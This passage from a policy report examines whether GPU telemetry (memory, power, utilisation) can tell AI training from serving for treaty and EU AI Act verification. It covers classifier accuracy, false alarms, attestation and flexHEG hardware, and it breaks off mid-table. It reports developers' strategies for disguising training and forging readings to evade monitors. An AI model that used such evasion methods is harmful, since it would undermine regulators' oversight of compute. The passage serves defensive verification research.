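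Yang, Li and Wen (2026), in *CTRL*, timed this process for an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. With conventional software, the chips spent 56 percent of each step writing answers, 39 percent scoring and learning from them, and 5 percent switching between the two. Across the eight workloads they timed, writing took 32 to 71 percent of the step. A short sample from such a run could easily capture only serving.

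Writing answers accounts for a larger share of the run's time than of its arithmetic. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, training on it takes six, and this kind of run usually adds two more to compare the answer with an earlier version of the model. If the developer trains on every answer, the updates account for about 60 percent of the operations. Writing is slow because the chip spends most of its time fetching weights and cache from memory. Yang and colleagues found that the main arithmetic units on H100s were active 10 percent of the time during writing and 56 percent during training.

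During reinforcement learning, a chip's memory contents change sharply between training and generating answers, because the data for both seldom fits at once. In *Rollplex*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) itemised what each chip would have to hold for a 32-billion-parameter model that handles video. Training needed 68 GiB for weights, gradients and optimizer data, and another 28 GiB for activations. Generating answers needed 15 GiB for a separate copy of the weights and 29 GiB for the cache. With some smaller items, the total would be about 165 GiB on a chip with 80 GB. Their software therefore deletes the cache before training reaches its peak memory use and loads the optimizer data a piece at a time. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system that can move the entire training process, including its weights, off the chip between updates.

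This movement may leave total memory use almost unchanged. In *RLLaVA* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about 21 GB while writing answers and 21 to 22 GB while learning from them. A verifier would have to know what was in memory or monitor the data moving between the chip and the server's main memory.

Yang and colleagues built a system that removes even that alternation by generating answers and training on every chip at the same time. It keeps the optimizer's data in host memory and sends the model's layers through the chip a few at a time. With a 14-billion-parameter model on H100s, training took only 5.4 GiB per chip, leaving 44.7 GiB for the cache. By memory alone, this looks very much like a server. But the arithmetic units were active 51 percent of the time, five times as much as when the chips only generated answers. Yang and colleagues designed the system for speed,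 and it processed between 1.11 and 2.24 times as many tokens per second as the better of two existing methods. A verifier should therefore expect honest developers to produce footprints like this.

Other developers run the two tasks on different chips. The chips that generate answers then never hold gradients, so a monitor that examined each chip separately would correctly classify its work as serving, even though the chip is part of a training run. Unlike ordinary servers, these chips keep receiving new weights. A full update for the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB per copy, which should be noticeable in network traffic, but a LoRA update is only about 0.4 GB.

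A key-value cache does not prove that hardware is serving a model either. *PrefixFlow* (2026) describes training software that keeps one during the training phase itself. When several answers share a prompt, the software processes the prompt once and reuses the stored keys and values for all of them.

### Models that change while in use

Some researchers want models to keep learning after release. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes continual learning from ordinary serving by whether the system keeps something from an exchange that affects its later answers. Ordinary serving normally leaves the system unchanged, even when the model does a great deal of extra computation on a hard question, for example by writing many answers and choosing the most common.

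Where the system stores what it learns affects detection. If it saves notes in an external store and reads them back later, the parameters stay the same and the chips only do serving. If it updates the parameters, the chips also do some training, either between requests or alongside them. One method in the survey, TTRL, has the model learn from its own answers to new questions without being given the correct answers. A provider using such a method on a public service would have legitimate reasons to train and serve on the same hardware, possibly all the time. A rule that allowed serving but banned all training would have to forbid this or set a limit on how much updating is acceptable.

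### Whether the distinction will last

In the taxonomy of hardware-level mechanisms, Ansari argues that the line between training and serving may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, partly because classifiers can separate the two only while their computations look different, and that difference may shrink. Fine-tuning is also becoming more powerful. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training, according to work that Ansari cites, and is so common that regulators could not realistically track all of it.

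Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can become more capable after training if its operator lets it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or use software tools. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation while serving. The training thresholds compared in the paper, including the EU's, attach no duties to computation used for serving. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and serving computation. A regulator using this measure would need to know how much serving a site does, so showing that no training was taking place would not be enough.

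These are good reasons to doubt that a training threshold can be the only test of risk, though Ansari still considers it useful for identifying models that need closer attention. They are weaker reasons to think that training will become undetectable. Rahman and Tajdari reply, in effect, that changing a model's weights takes energy. Because of the backward pass, training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as only processing it. A developer can spread that energy use over more time or more chips, but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

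The argument is strongest for large updates. A fine-tuning job at the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 70 hours at 40 percent utilisation. An operator would find it hard to pass off that much extra work as serving, especially if the verifier knows how much traffic the service has.

The training signal is weaker for LoRA. An ordinary backward pass sends the error back through the layers and calculates gradients for the weights, and these two steps take roughly equal compute. LoRA skips nearly all of the second step because most weights are frozen. Training then takes about four operations per parameter for each token instead of six, compared with two for the forward pass alone. LoRA jobs also tend to be short, and they were the hardest kind of training for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to detect. How much this matters depends on whether the rules cover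 such small jobs.

### Which fine-tuning developers must report

Under the EU's AI Act, they mostly do not. *Guidelines on the Scope of Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) uses a threshold of one third of the original training compute to indicate whether a modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

If the original training run for the 70-billion-parameter model took 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, as in the earlier example of 1,000 H100s working for 90 days, a modifier would reach the one-third threshold at about 10^24 FLOP, or 2.5 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning. The billion-token job described above is about 2,500 times smaller. For Llama 3.1-405B, the threshold is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about 37 days.

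If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed one. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 is the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

A modifier who crosses the threshold does not always have to notify the Commission. If the original model has no systemic risk, the modifier must document the modification, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. A modifier who starts with a smaller model but brings the combined total above 10^25 FLOP would presumably also have to notify the Commission, since it counts the computation used to produce any existing weights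 that a developer builds on.

The one-third test applies only to outside companies. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the computation counts towards that model's total. It can be unclear who is modifying the model, because many customers fine-tune through a provider's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and treats control of the weights as an important factor.

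The Commission's counting rules also affect reinforcement learning. For a model with systemic risk, the total includes computation spent generating private training data, even data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. This seems to cover the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, so some work that is physically identical to serving would legally count as training. For other models, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating parameters, so it is less clear whether those answers count. Recalculating activations to save memory doesn't count in either case.

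The European Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding, though it will base its enforcement on them. It also accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it calls mainly forward-looking. An amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

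Some legal scholars would classify modifications by type instead. Under a proposal by Hacker and Holweg, described in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and the removal of a model's safeguards both count as substantial, but minor fine-tuning does not. This would catch some small but important changes that the one-third test misses. But it would be much harder to enforce using memory readings or any other hardware signal, because a verifier would need to know the purpose of the training as well as its size.

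*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals and finds only one with a numerical limit on training after the initial run, the 10^23 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. *Thomson* (2026) describes two models made by further training existing ones. The larger project took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 88,000 hours of work on NVIDIA B200 chips, which a thousand chips could finish in under four days. The paper concludes that neither model reaches the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, though it counts only the new training, and the Commission would add the computation used to train the original models. The larger project would be illegal under the draft treaty, and inspectors would have to detect those four days of training on chips that might spend the rest of the year serving models.

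## Recognising training from memory and other chip readings

A monitor using only memory readings would often confuse training with serving, so researchers combine those readings with other measurements the chips already make. Rahman and Tajdari published the most direct test of this approach in June 2026 and presented it at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They built a classifier, a program that labels a chip's activity as training or something else, then spent five rounds trying to fool it and improving it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would need such a method.

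### What the chips report

NVIDIA's chips measure their own activity, and software can read these measurements through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second: memory used, memory utilisation, GPU utilisation, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over PCIe, which connects the chip to the rest of the server. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine. Taking the readings doesn't measurably slow the job, and the readings contain no weights or training data.

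The two main memory readings are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's *nvmlMemory_t* defines "memory used" as everything that programs have allocated, plus a small amount that the driver sets aside, so it includes space that a program has claimed but not filled. "Memory utilisation", according to NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, is the percentage of time that the chip spent reading or writing memory over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second. In *memory metric reported by NVML and nvdia-smi seems to differ*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked why one tool gave 40 percent when 6,715 of the chip's 7,982 MiB, or 84 percent, was occupied. Both figures were right, because the first measured activity and the second measured space. On a vLLM server that has reserved its cache, memory used stays flat while memory utilisation follows demand.

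GPU utilisation is the percentage of time that at least one program is running on the chip, so it can be 100 percent while most of the arithmetic units are idle.

The readings can be incomplete or misleading. According to NVIDIA's guide to its command-line monitoring tool, GPU and memory utilisation are unavailable when an operator has split a chip into several smaller virtual ones. On systems where the operating system manages the chip's memory, memory used can stay high after a program ends, because the operating system typically doesn't release the space. Each PCIe reading covers only the previous 20 milliseconds, so a monitor that takes one reading per second measures traffic only 2 percent of the time.

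### The recordings

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200 with 192 GB.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | Twenty families of evasion strategy |
| Serving | 352 | Language models of up to 671 billion parameters, speech recognition, image generation |
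| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each. A real training run lasts weeks or months, so these recordings overrepresent the start of a job, when memory is filling and the chip is warming up. Each run used a single server with at most eight GPUs.

### Turning readings into a label

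The researchers divided each recording into 30-second windows, each overlapping the next by 15 seconds, which produced 26,496 windows. They calculated 166 features, or summary numbers, from each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics such as the average, spread and maximum of each reading. Others describe patterns over time, such as how closely power resembles its value ten seconds earlier, or whether it rises and falls at a regular interval.

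Several features describe memory use, including its slope, how much it grows in the first 30 seconds, and how long it takes to level off. These can help separate a training job, whose memory fills in stages over the first steps, from a server, whose memory use stays flat once it has reserved its cache. But the growth is only visible if the monitor is running when the job starts. A verifier who connected on the fortieth day of a training run would probably see flat memory use from the first reading.

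Rahman and Tajdari also measured how closely power and memory rise and fall together. They don't specify the formula or say which memory reading they used, but the standard measure of correlation is

r = Σ(Pₜ − P̄)(Mₜ − M̄) / √[Σ(Pₜ − P̄)² × Σ(Mₜ − M̄)²]

where Pₜ and Mₜ are power and memory at time t, and P̄ and M̄ are their averages over the window. A value near 1 means that they rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means that they show no such relationship. If memory used stays constant throughout the window, the formula divides by zero and r has no value. This would happen with a server that has reserved all its memory, and also with a training job whose software keeps freed memory for reuse. Memory utilisation varies with the work and would probably be more informative here.

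The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, built from a random selection of the examples. Together, the trees estimate the probability that the window shows training. The forest was right 98.2 percent of the time, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score, was right 89.8 percent of the time. The difference suggests that combinations of features matter, and that separate thresholds on power or memory would not do as well.

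### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar work

The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of the runs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every run had been in a test group. It labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference, and lengthening them to two minutes never brought accuracy above 99 percent.

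Rahman and Tajdari present 98.2 percent as the result for undisguised work, but the number of runs shows that it covers the whole collection, including the disguised training. The classifier had also been trained on examples of most of the programs used to test it. They never split the windows from one run between the training and test sets, but another run of the same program could be in the training set. In a harder test, they trained the classifier on all but one of the ordinary programs and tested it on the one left out. This is closer to what a verifier would face with an unfamiliar customer, and average accuracy was still high, at 97.6 percent.

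The classifier also worked on chip models that were new to it. The researchers trained it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100 percent for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4 percent in one place and 99.8 in another. These figures are higher than the main result, probably because the chip was new to the classifier but most of the programs were not. Training on a single chip model was less reliable. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip was consistently more than 90 percent accurate on the others, but one trained on a consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, which is a modest requirement.

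The choice of workloads is a bigger limitation. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test serving a model to many users at once, the main activity a large AI data centre would declare. Their categories of ordinary training also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a chip may spend half its time generating answers. They tested only NVIDIA chips, so the results provide no evidence about Google's TPUs or Huawei's accelerators.

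### How many alarms would be right

The 3.06 percent false-positive rate is the share of non-training windows that the classifier flags. A verifier deciding whether to investigate needs a different figure, the share of flagged windows that really are training. This depends on how common training is. If p is the share of windows that are training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

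Suppose that 1 window in 100 comes from training. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 come from training, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its 402 alarms are correct.

| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 54% (roughly the share in the test) | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If training took up 1 percent of windows and recall stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1 percent for half the alarms to be right, and to about 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be right. The user can reduce false alarms by raising the probability threshold for an alarm, but the classifier will then miss more training. A regulator looking for a secret run might prefer a lower threshold.

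The number of false alarms is a problem in itself. A site with 1,000 chips produces 2.88 million separate 30-second windows a day. If the chips only served models, a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent would mean about 88,000 false alarms a day.

No sensible verifier would act on one window. Repeated readings help a great deal if the errors are independent, because a serving chip would then have almost no chance of raising false alarms in more than half of the 120 windows in an hour. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. A false-positive rate of 3 percent could mean that the classifier misreads each job in 3 percent of its windows, or that it always misreads 3 percent of jobs. Taking more readings solves the problem only in the first case, and the published figures don't show which case applies.

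A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of repeated readings. If any two of n readings have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, an hour's 120 windows are worth about nine independent readings. With 0.5, they are worth two.

Some evidence suggests that certain jobs could resemble training for as long as they run. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated how many operations each performed per byte moved from memory. The result fell within the range for training in 101 of them, or 35 percent. Their classifier therefore also uses patterns over time, but the overlap suggests that a monitor would repeatedly mistake some honest operators' work for training.

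If a job repeatedly causes false alarms, a verifier may need to investigate it only once. After checking the operator's records, the verifier could treat later alarms with the same pattern as explained. However, a developer who learned of this could try to hide a training run by imitating that pattern.

Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip is training something, which may be legal. To find large runs, a verifier would have to consider how many chips raise alarms and for how long. At 40 percent utilisation, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 H100-hours. Adding up the flagged hours would not reveal it at a large site. If 10,000 H100s spent a year serving models, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2.7 million chip-hours, nearly four times as many as the run would use. The run would be easier to find if it were concentrated on 1,000 of the chips for a month, because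 nearly all 1,000 would raise alarms at once, which random errors would not produce.

### Developers who try to hide training

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training and measured how often the existing classifier detected the disguised runs. They then added those runs to its training examples. For the final test of each strategy, they excluded that strategy's runs, to see how the classifier would handle a disguise that was not in its training examples. This approach assumes that nobody has forged the readings, whereas *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) does not.

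| Round and class of evasion | Detection by a classifier trained only on ordinary work | Detection by the previous round's classifier | Detection after retraining, with the strategy left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulating utilisation | 6–96% | Same | 59–100% |
| 2. Reducing memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3. Presenting training as serving | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
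| 4. Combined methods, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5. Evader knows the classifier | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on ordinary work is inadequate, since one evasion strategy escaped it completely. Once retrained on examples of a strategy, the classifier detected every case. Against strategies it had not seen, and whose designers did not know its inner workings, its mean detection rate was 95.2 percent.

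This mean gives equal weight to 18 families of strategy, but a developer would choose the one most likely to work. The classifier detected the most successful of the 18 only 59 percent of the time. The tests that left out a strategy have no separate false-positive rates, which matters because a classifier could reach 100 percent detection by labelling everything as training. The 3.06 percent false-positive rate comes from the main test, where the classifier had seen examples of the strategies.

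Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to detect, at 99.6 percent or better for all four families. This is encouraging, because any run large enough to concern a regulator needs many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to the classifier learning to recognise traffic between chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. But their nine readings measure traffic only over PCIe, so any NVLink signal must have reached the classifier indirectly, perhaps through changes in power while the chips waited for data. They expect training on many servers to be distinctive too, because the chips communicate so much, but they have not tested this.

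Detection was much worse when the evader could study the classifier. It averaged 87 percent for disguised full fine-tuning and 43 percent for disguised LoRA, based on only three variants. LoRA's signal was already weak before any disguise. If 43 percent means that the classifier flagged 43 percent of the windows, the job would still raise alarms about 14 times as often as ordinary serving. A verifier who watched for long enough might notice, but LoRA jobs are often too short for that.

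The study treats this kind of evader as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. That may be fair for a customer of a cloud company. But in a treaty between rival states, each side would probably insist on examining any software used to check its compliance, so a government that wanted to cheat would already have a copy. For a treaty, the range of 43 to 87 percent may be a better guide than 95 percent. Even that range may be too high, because the disguises used only ordinary PyTorch software and the researchers did not test an evader who writes custom code for the chips.

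Disguising training also takes extra time or hardware. If a developer can spend only a tenth of the chips' time on training, a run that would take 1,000 H100s 90 days needs either 10,000 H100s or nearly two and a half years. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this overhead would make evasion uneconomic for the largest models, but they leave measuring it to future work. The argument is weaker for a developer training a smaller model, or for a state that cares more about secrecy than money.

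### What memory adds to power

The study does not show how much the memory readings contributed. Rahman and Tajdari say they ranked the features by importance, but the chart they refer to shows detection rates for each strategy. They also report no test with the memory features removed, which would be the simplest way to find out.

The order in which they added features only hints at how much the memory features helped. They added the correlation between power and memory in the third round, along with a measure of cumulative energy. In the fifth round, they added memory growth in the first 30 seconds and the time memory took to level off, along with more recordings of ordinary serving. Detection improved both times, but the memory features may not have been the reason.

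The version recommended for practical use first decides whether the chip is doing AI work at all, relying heavily on absolute levels, including peak memory use. It then decides whether that work is training or serving using only ratios and patterns over time, so it does not identify training by a large memory footprint.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another ICML 2026 workshop paper, suggests that power readings alone can do much to identify language-model training. It describes a verifier that learned only from power recordings of Llama training runs and measured how far a new recording was from those. Training runs for Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama runs. Serving and the training of an image classifier were further away. BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary.

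This kind of verifier seems better suited to confirming a declared training run than to finding a hidden one. A developer who has declared a run wants the recording to look like training, whereas one hiding a run only has to make it look different from the Llama examples. The experiments also used a single GPU and no disguised jobs. Still, they show that ordinary language-model training has a recognisable power-use pattern, so the benefit of memory readings would have to be shown mainly on the difficult cases.

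### Does energy use give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to defeat other features, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as only processing it. They also cite a study of Microsoft's data centres in which serving drew less power than training.

The physics is sound, but the factor of three applies per token, and NVML doesn't count tokens. A chip that trains on 1,000 tokens a second could draw the same power as one that processes 3,000 tokens a second without training. A verifier can't tell the two apart from power readings without knowing how many tokens the chip has processed.

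Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, help test the argument with recordings of power taken about ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. In both kinds of run, power rose with the amount of work until it approached the chip's limit (700 watts for an H100). Beyond that point, additional work took longer and power hardly changed. A busy server and a training job can therefore draw about the same power.

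The energy used per token in serving also varies far more than threefold. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of requests that a server handled at once from 1 to 256, the energy per generated token fell by a factor of between 17 and 72. To estimate the energy used, even a verifier who knew the number of tokens would need to know how the server had grouped the requests.

Changes in power over time are more useful than the power level for telling training from serving. Fine-tuning repeats the same steps, and power drops at intervals when the job pauses to save its progress. Power during serving depends on when users send requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows power on an H100 rising sharply as requests arrived, staying level while the model wrote its answers, and falling as requests finished. But Wang and colleagues found that serving can be regular too. If a server always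 handles a fixed number of similar requests, many of them start and finish together, and power rises and falls in a steady cycle. A classifier trained on artificial serving tests might therefore learn the wrong pattern for a public service, where requests arrive unevenly.

A monitor that samples once a second cannot identify a cycle shorter than two seconds, and such a cycle may appear in the readings as a slower one that does not exist. Wang and colleagues warn that the sensors on the A100 and H100 measure power during only part of the running time and may average it, which hides short peaks.

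Energy readings would be much more informative if a verifier also had reliable records of what the server had done. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a server's power from the chip, the model, the number of active requests and their length. Its median error was 2.7 percent across 253 runs. With a reliable request log, a verifier could calculate how much power the declared work should take and check whether the server used more.

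This would catch a large diversion of computing power but might miss a small one. At 700 watts per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 490 megawatt-hours, while 10,000 H100s running at that power would use about 61,000 megawatt-hours in a year. The hidden run would be 0.8 percent of that total, well within the formula's error. If the chips were already near their power limit, the extra work would slow answers to users but barely change power use. The energy argument shows that hidden training must use resources somewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that a verifier can detect that use.

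### More detailed readings

Newer chips can provide better information with little extra overhead. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, a slide deck by Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), describes additional readings available since the H100's generation. These include how busy the chip's processor cores are, which is more useful than knowing only whether any program is running. The chip adds up activity continuously, so a monitor doesn't miss short bursts between readings. The monitor can take a reading every 100 milliseconds, ten times as often as Rahman and Tajdari did.

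Other counters on the same chips record how active the main arithmetic units are and how much data moves over NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding these to their method. This could help considerably, because Yang and colleagues found the arithmetic units much busier during training than when a model was writing answers. The difference is smaller when a server is reading long prompts, which also keeps the arithmetic units busy.

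Profiling software gives even more detail, recording what each small program on the chip does. *Wave*, a project accepted by the computer architecture conference ASPLOS in 2026, uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler to check the size of a model that a chip is serving, but it does not detect training. Its tests measure whether the profiler's readings can expose a claimed minimum size that is 25 percent too high or a claimed maximum that is 25 percent too low. This could help a customer check that a cloud company is running the model it promised, or help an inspector enforce a limit on the size of models in use.

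Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown from this kind of profiling at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. No operator would accept this slowdown continuously, but profiling one minute's work a day would add 12 to 53 minutes, or about 1 to 4 percent of the day. However, a developer who knew when the check was coming could pause training until it was over.

Building the checks into the chip could avoid most of this slowdown. *ShadowScope* (2025) detects attacks that interfere with a program by comparing the program's activity with a recording of it running correctly. A version with checks built into the chip slowed programs by about 4.6 percent on average. The method needs a trusted recording of the program, which a verifier could obtain for declared work but not for an unreported training run.

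## Guarding against false readings

The classifier's accuracy figures all depend on the readings being genuine. A memory reading passes through several layers of software before it reaches a verifier. The driver and the chip's firmware (a low-level program that runs on the chip) track how much memory programs have claimed. The NVML library fetches that reading and gives it to a monitoring program, which sends it over a network. On an ordinary server, the administrator can replace all of this software except the firmware.

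An operator who is hiding work from a regulator can falsify the readings, which a cloud tenant usually can't do. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that such an operator could report made-up readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one ran. A better classifier would not help, because the readings would not come from the job on the chip.

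Reported memory use is particularly weak evidence here. A server that has reserved its cache reports the same number for hours, so an invented figure would look no different from a real one. No meter exists to check memory use independently, as one does for power. Rahman and Tajdari used a plug-in meter to check the power a chip reported for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

### Three guarantees

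Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that a verifier would need from the hardware before relying on an operator's readings.

The monitoring program must get its figures from the sensor through a protected path, such as firmware that the operator cannot modify. Otherwise, anyone who controls the driver can substitute false figures.

The readings must then reach the verifier unchanged and up to date. The chip can sign each one with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that the verifier can detect any later change. However, a genuine reading from last week would still have a valid signature. To prevent replay, the verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the chip signs the nonce together with the reading:

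report = reading, nonce, signature(key, reading, nonce)

An old report would contain the wrong nonce, so the verifier would reject it.

The monitoring software must be the version that the verifier approved. The hardware must check this when the software starts, for both the classifier and the program that collects the readings. Otherwise, an operator could install a classifier that labels every workload as serving.

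A verifier needs all three. For example, if the path from the sensor is unprotected, the chip may put a valid signature on a false reading.

### What chips sold in 2026 can prove

Current NVIDIA chips have some of the necessary parts. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that each chip in the two generations that include the H100, H200 and B200 has an identity key fused into it and a "root of trust", a built-in component that verifies the chip's identity and firmware. The chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and its hardware prevents any change to that firmware until the next reset.

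The chip can also prove its state to an outsider through attestation. NVIDIA runs a service that compares signed evidence from the GPU and the server's main processor with known good values. Intel (2026) offers a combined check of this kind for servers with H100s or B200s. Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it shows that the machine started in an approved state but not how much memory a job is using an hour later.

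These features belong to confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever owns the machine. Monitoring has nearly the opposite purpose, because it must give an outsider information about the customer's work. According to NVIDIA, the chip disables all its performance counters when confidential computing is on, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. The more detailed activity counters that could strengthen a training classifier would presumably be unavailable. ACM Queue describes a developer mode that allows performance measurements, and the attestation report shows when this mode is on. A verifier could insist on that mode, but the customer would lose some protection.

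| Guarantee | What current NVIDIA chips have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protected path from sensor to reader | Signed firmware that cannot change while the chip runs | Counters designed to resist tampering, and a way to read them without relying on the operator's driver |
| Signed, fresh readings | A hardware identity key and signed evidence, usually at start-up | Signed reports of memory use and activity throughout a job |
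| Verified monitoring software | Checks on the chip's firmware and on the server's protected software | An approved monitor that the operator cannot bypass |

A verifier could run monitoring software inside the protected environment on the server's main processor. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report for the British research agency ARIA discusses systems that use hardware keys to sign a record of the code and data used in a training run. These systems make the record of a declared run harder to falsify, but they don't stop an operator from starting another job without the monitor. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in such environments, and that NVIDIA does not claim its version can withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort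 to break it, but probably not against a capable state that has the machines in its own building.

Ansari judges that on-chip metering of computation still requires research and development, and points out that engineers designed today's counters for debugging. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

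### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed proposal for filling these gaps is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a small "guarantee processor" observes the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. It can sign a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model or the data. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. The design would be open source so that rival governments could look for back doors, and the rules could change only if the agreed parties approved.

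The guarantee processor could read the contents of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it could distinguish an optimizer's averages from a key-value cache. Total memory use alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The processor could also check the chip's instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use, so an operator would have to falsify several kinds of data consistently.

A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows damage after someone opens it, is enough if inspectors only want to verify past work. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently when someone tried to break in. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical protection. But these protect processors that handle encryption keys, and engineers would have to adapt the devices' enclosures to the size and heat of an AI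 accelerator.

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give the best security, but deployment would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips stopped being useful for frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread deployment.

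Adding a device to existing servers would be quicker. One option is a card in a spare PCIe slot that reads HBM directly, but a sophisticated operator might falsify the data as it passes through other components on the way to the card. As of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked this kind of access. A more promising option is to replace the network card that connects the server to the rest of the cluster. The new card could also read memory, and since the accelerators' traffic to other servers has to pass through it, an operator could not simply disconnect it and continue a large run.

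Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build by 2030. The prototype they mention measures power at high resolution, but the parts that would read and protect memory data are still designs. So for now, a verifier who distrusts the operator has to rely on instruments outside the chip.

### Measuring a chip's current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They took 10 million samples a second in five-second recordings. The probe belongs to the verifier and its readings don't pass through the operator's software, so the operator can change the result only by changing what the chip does or by tampering with the probe.

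The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier, a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's, was right 97 percent of the time on models not in its training examples. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so very fast sampling was unnecessary.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's update at the end of each training step, which serving doesn't have. The update's speed is limited by how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. With the standard Adam method, the chip reads 14 bytes for every parameter (the gradient, the high-precision weight and the two averages) and writes 14 bytes back. For an 8-billion-parameter model this comes to 224 GB, which takes an H200 about 47 milliseconds at its full memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second.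 The arithmetic would take only a millisecond or two, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle during the update and the chip briefly draws less current.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as serving. The table gives the share they detected, as 95 percent intervals across the 17 models.

| Class of disguise | Classifier trained only on ordinary work | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
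|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
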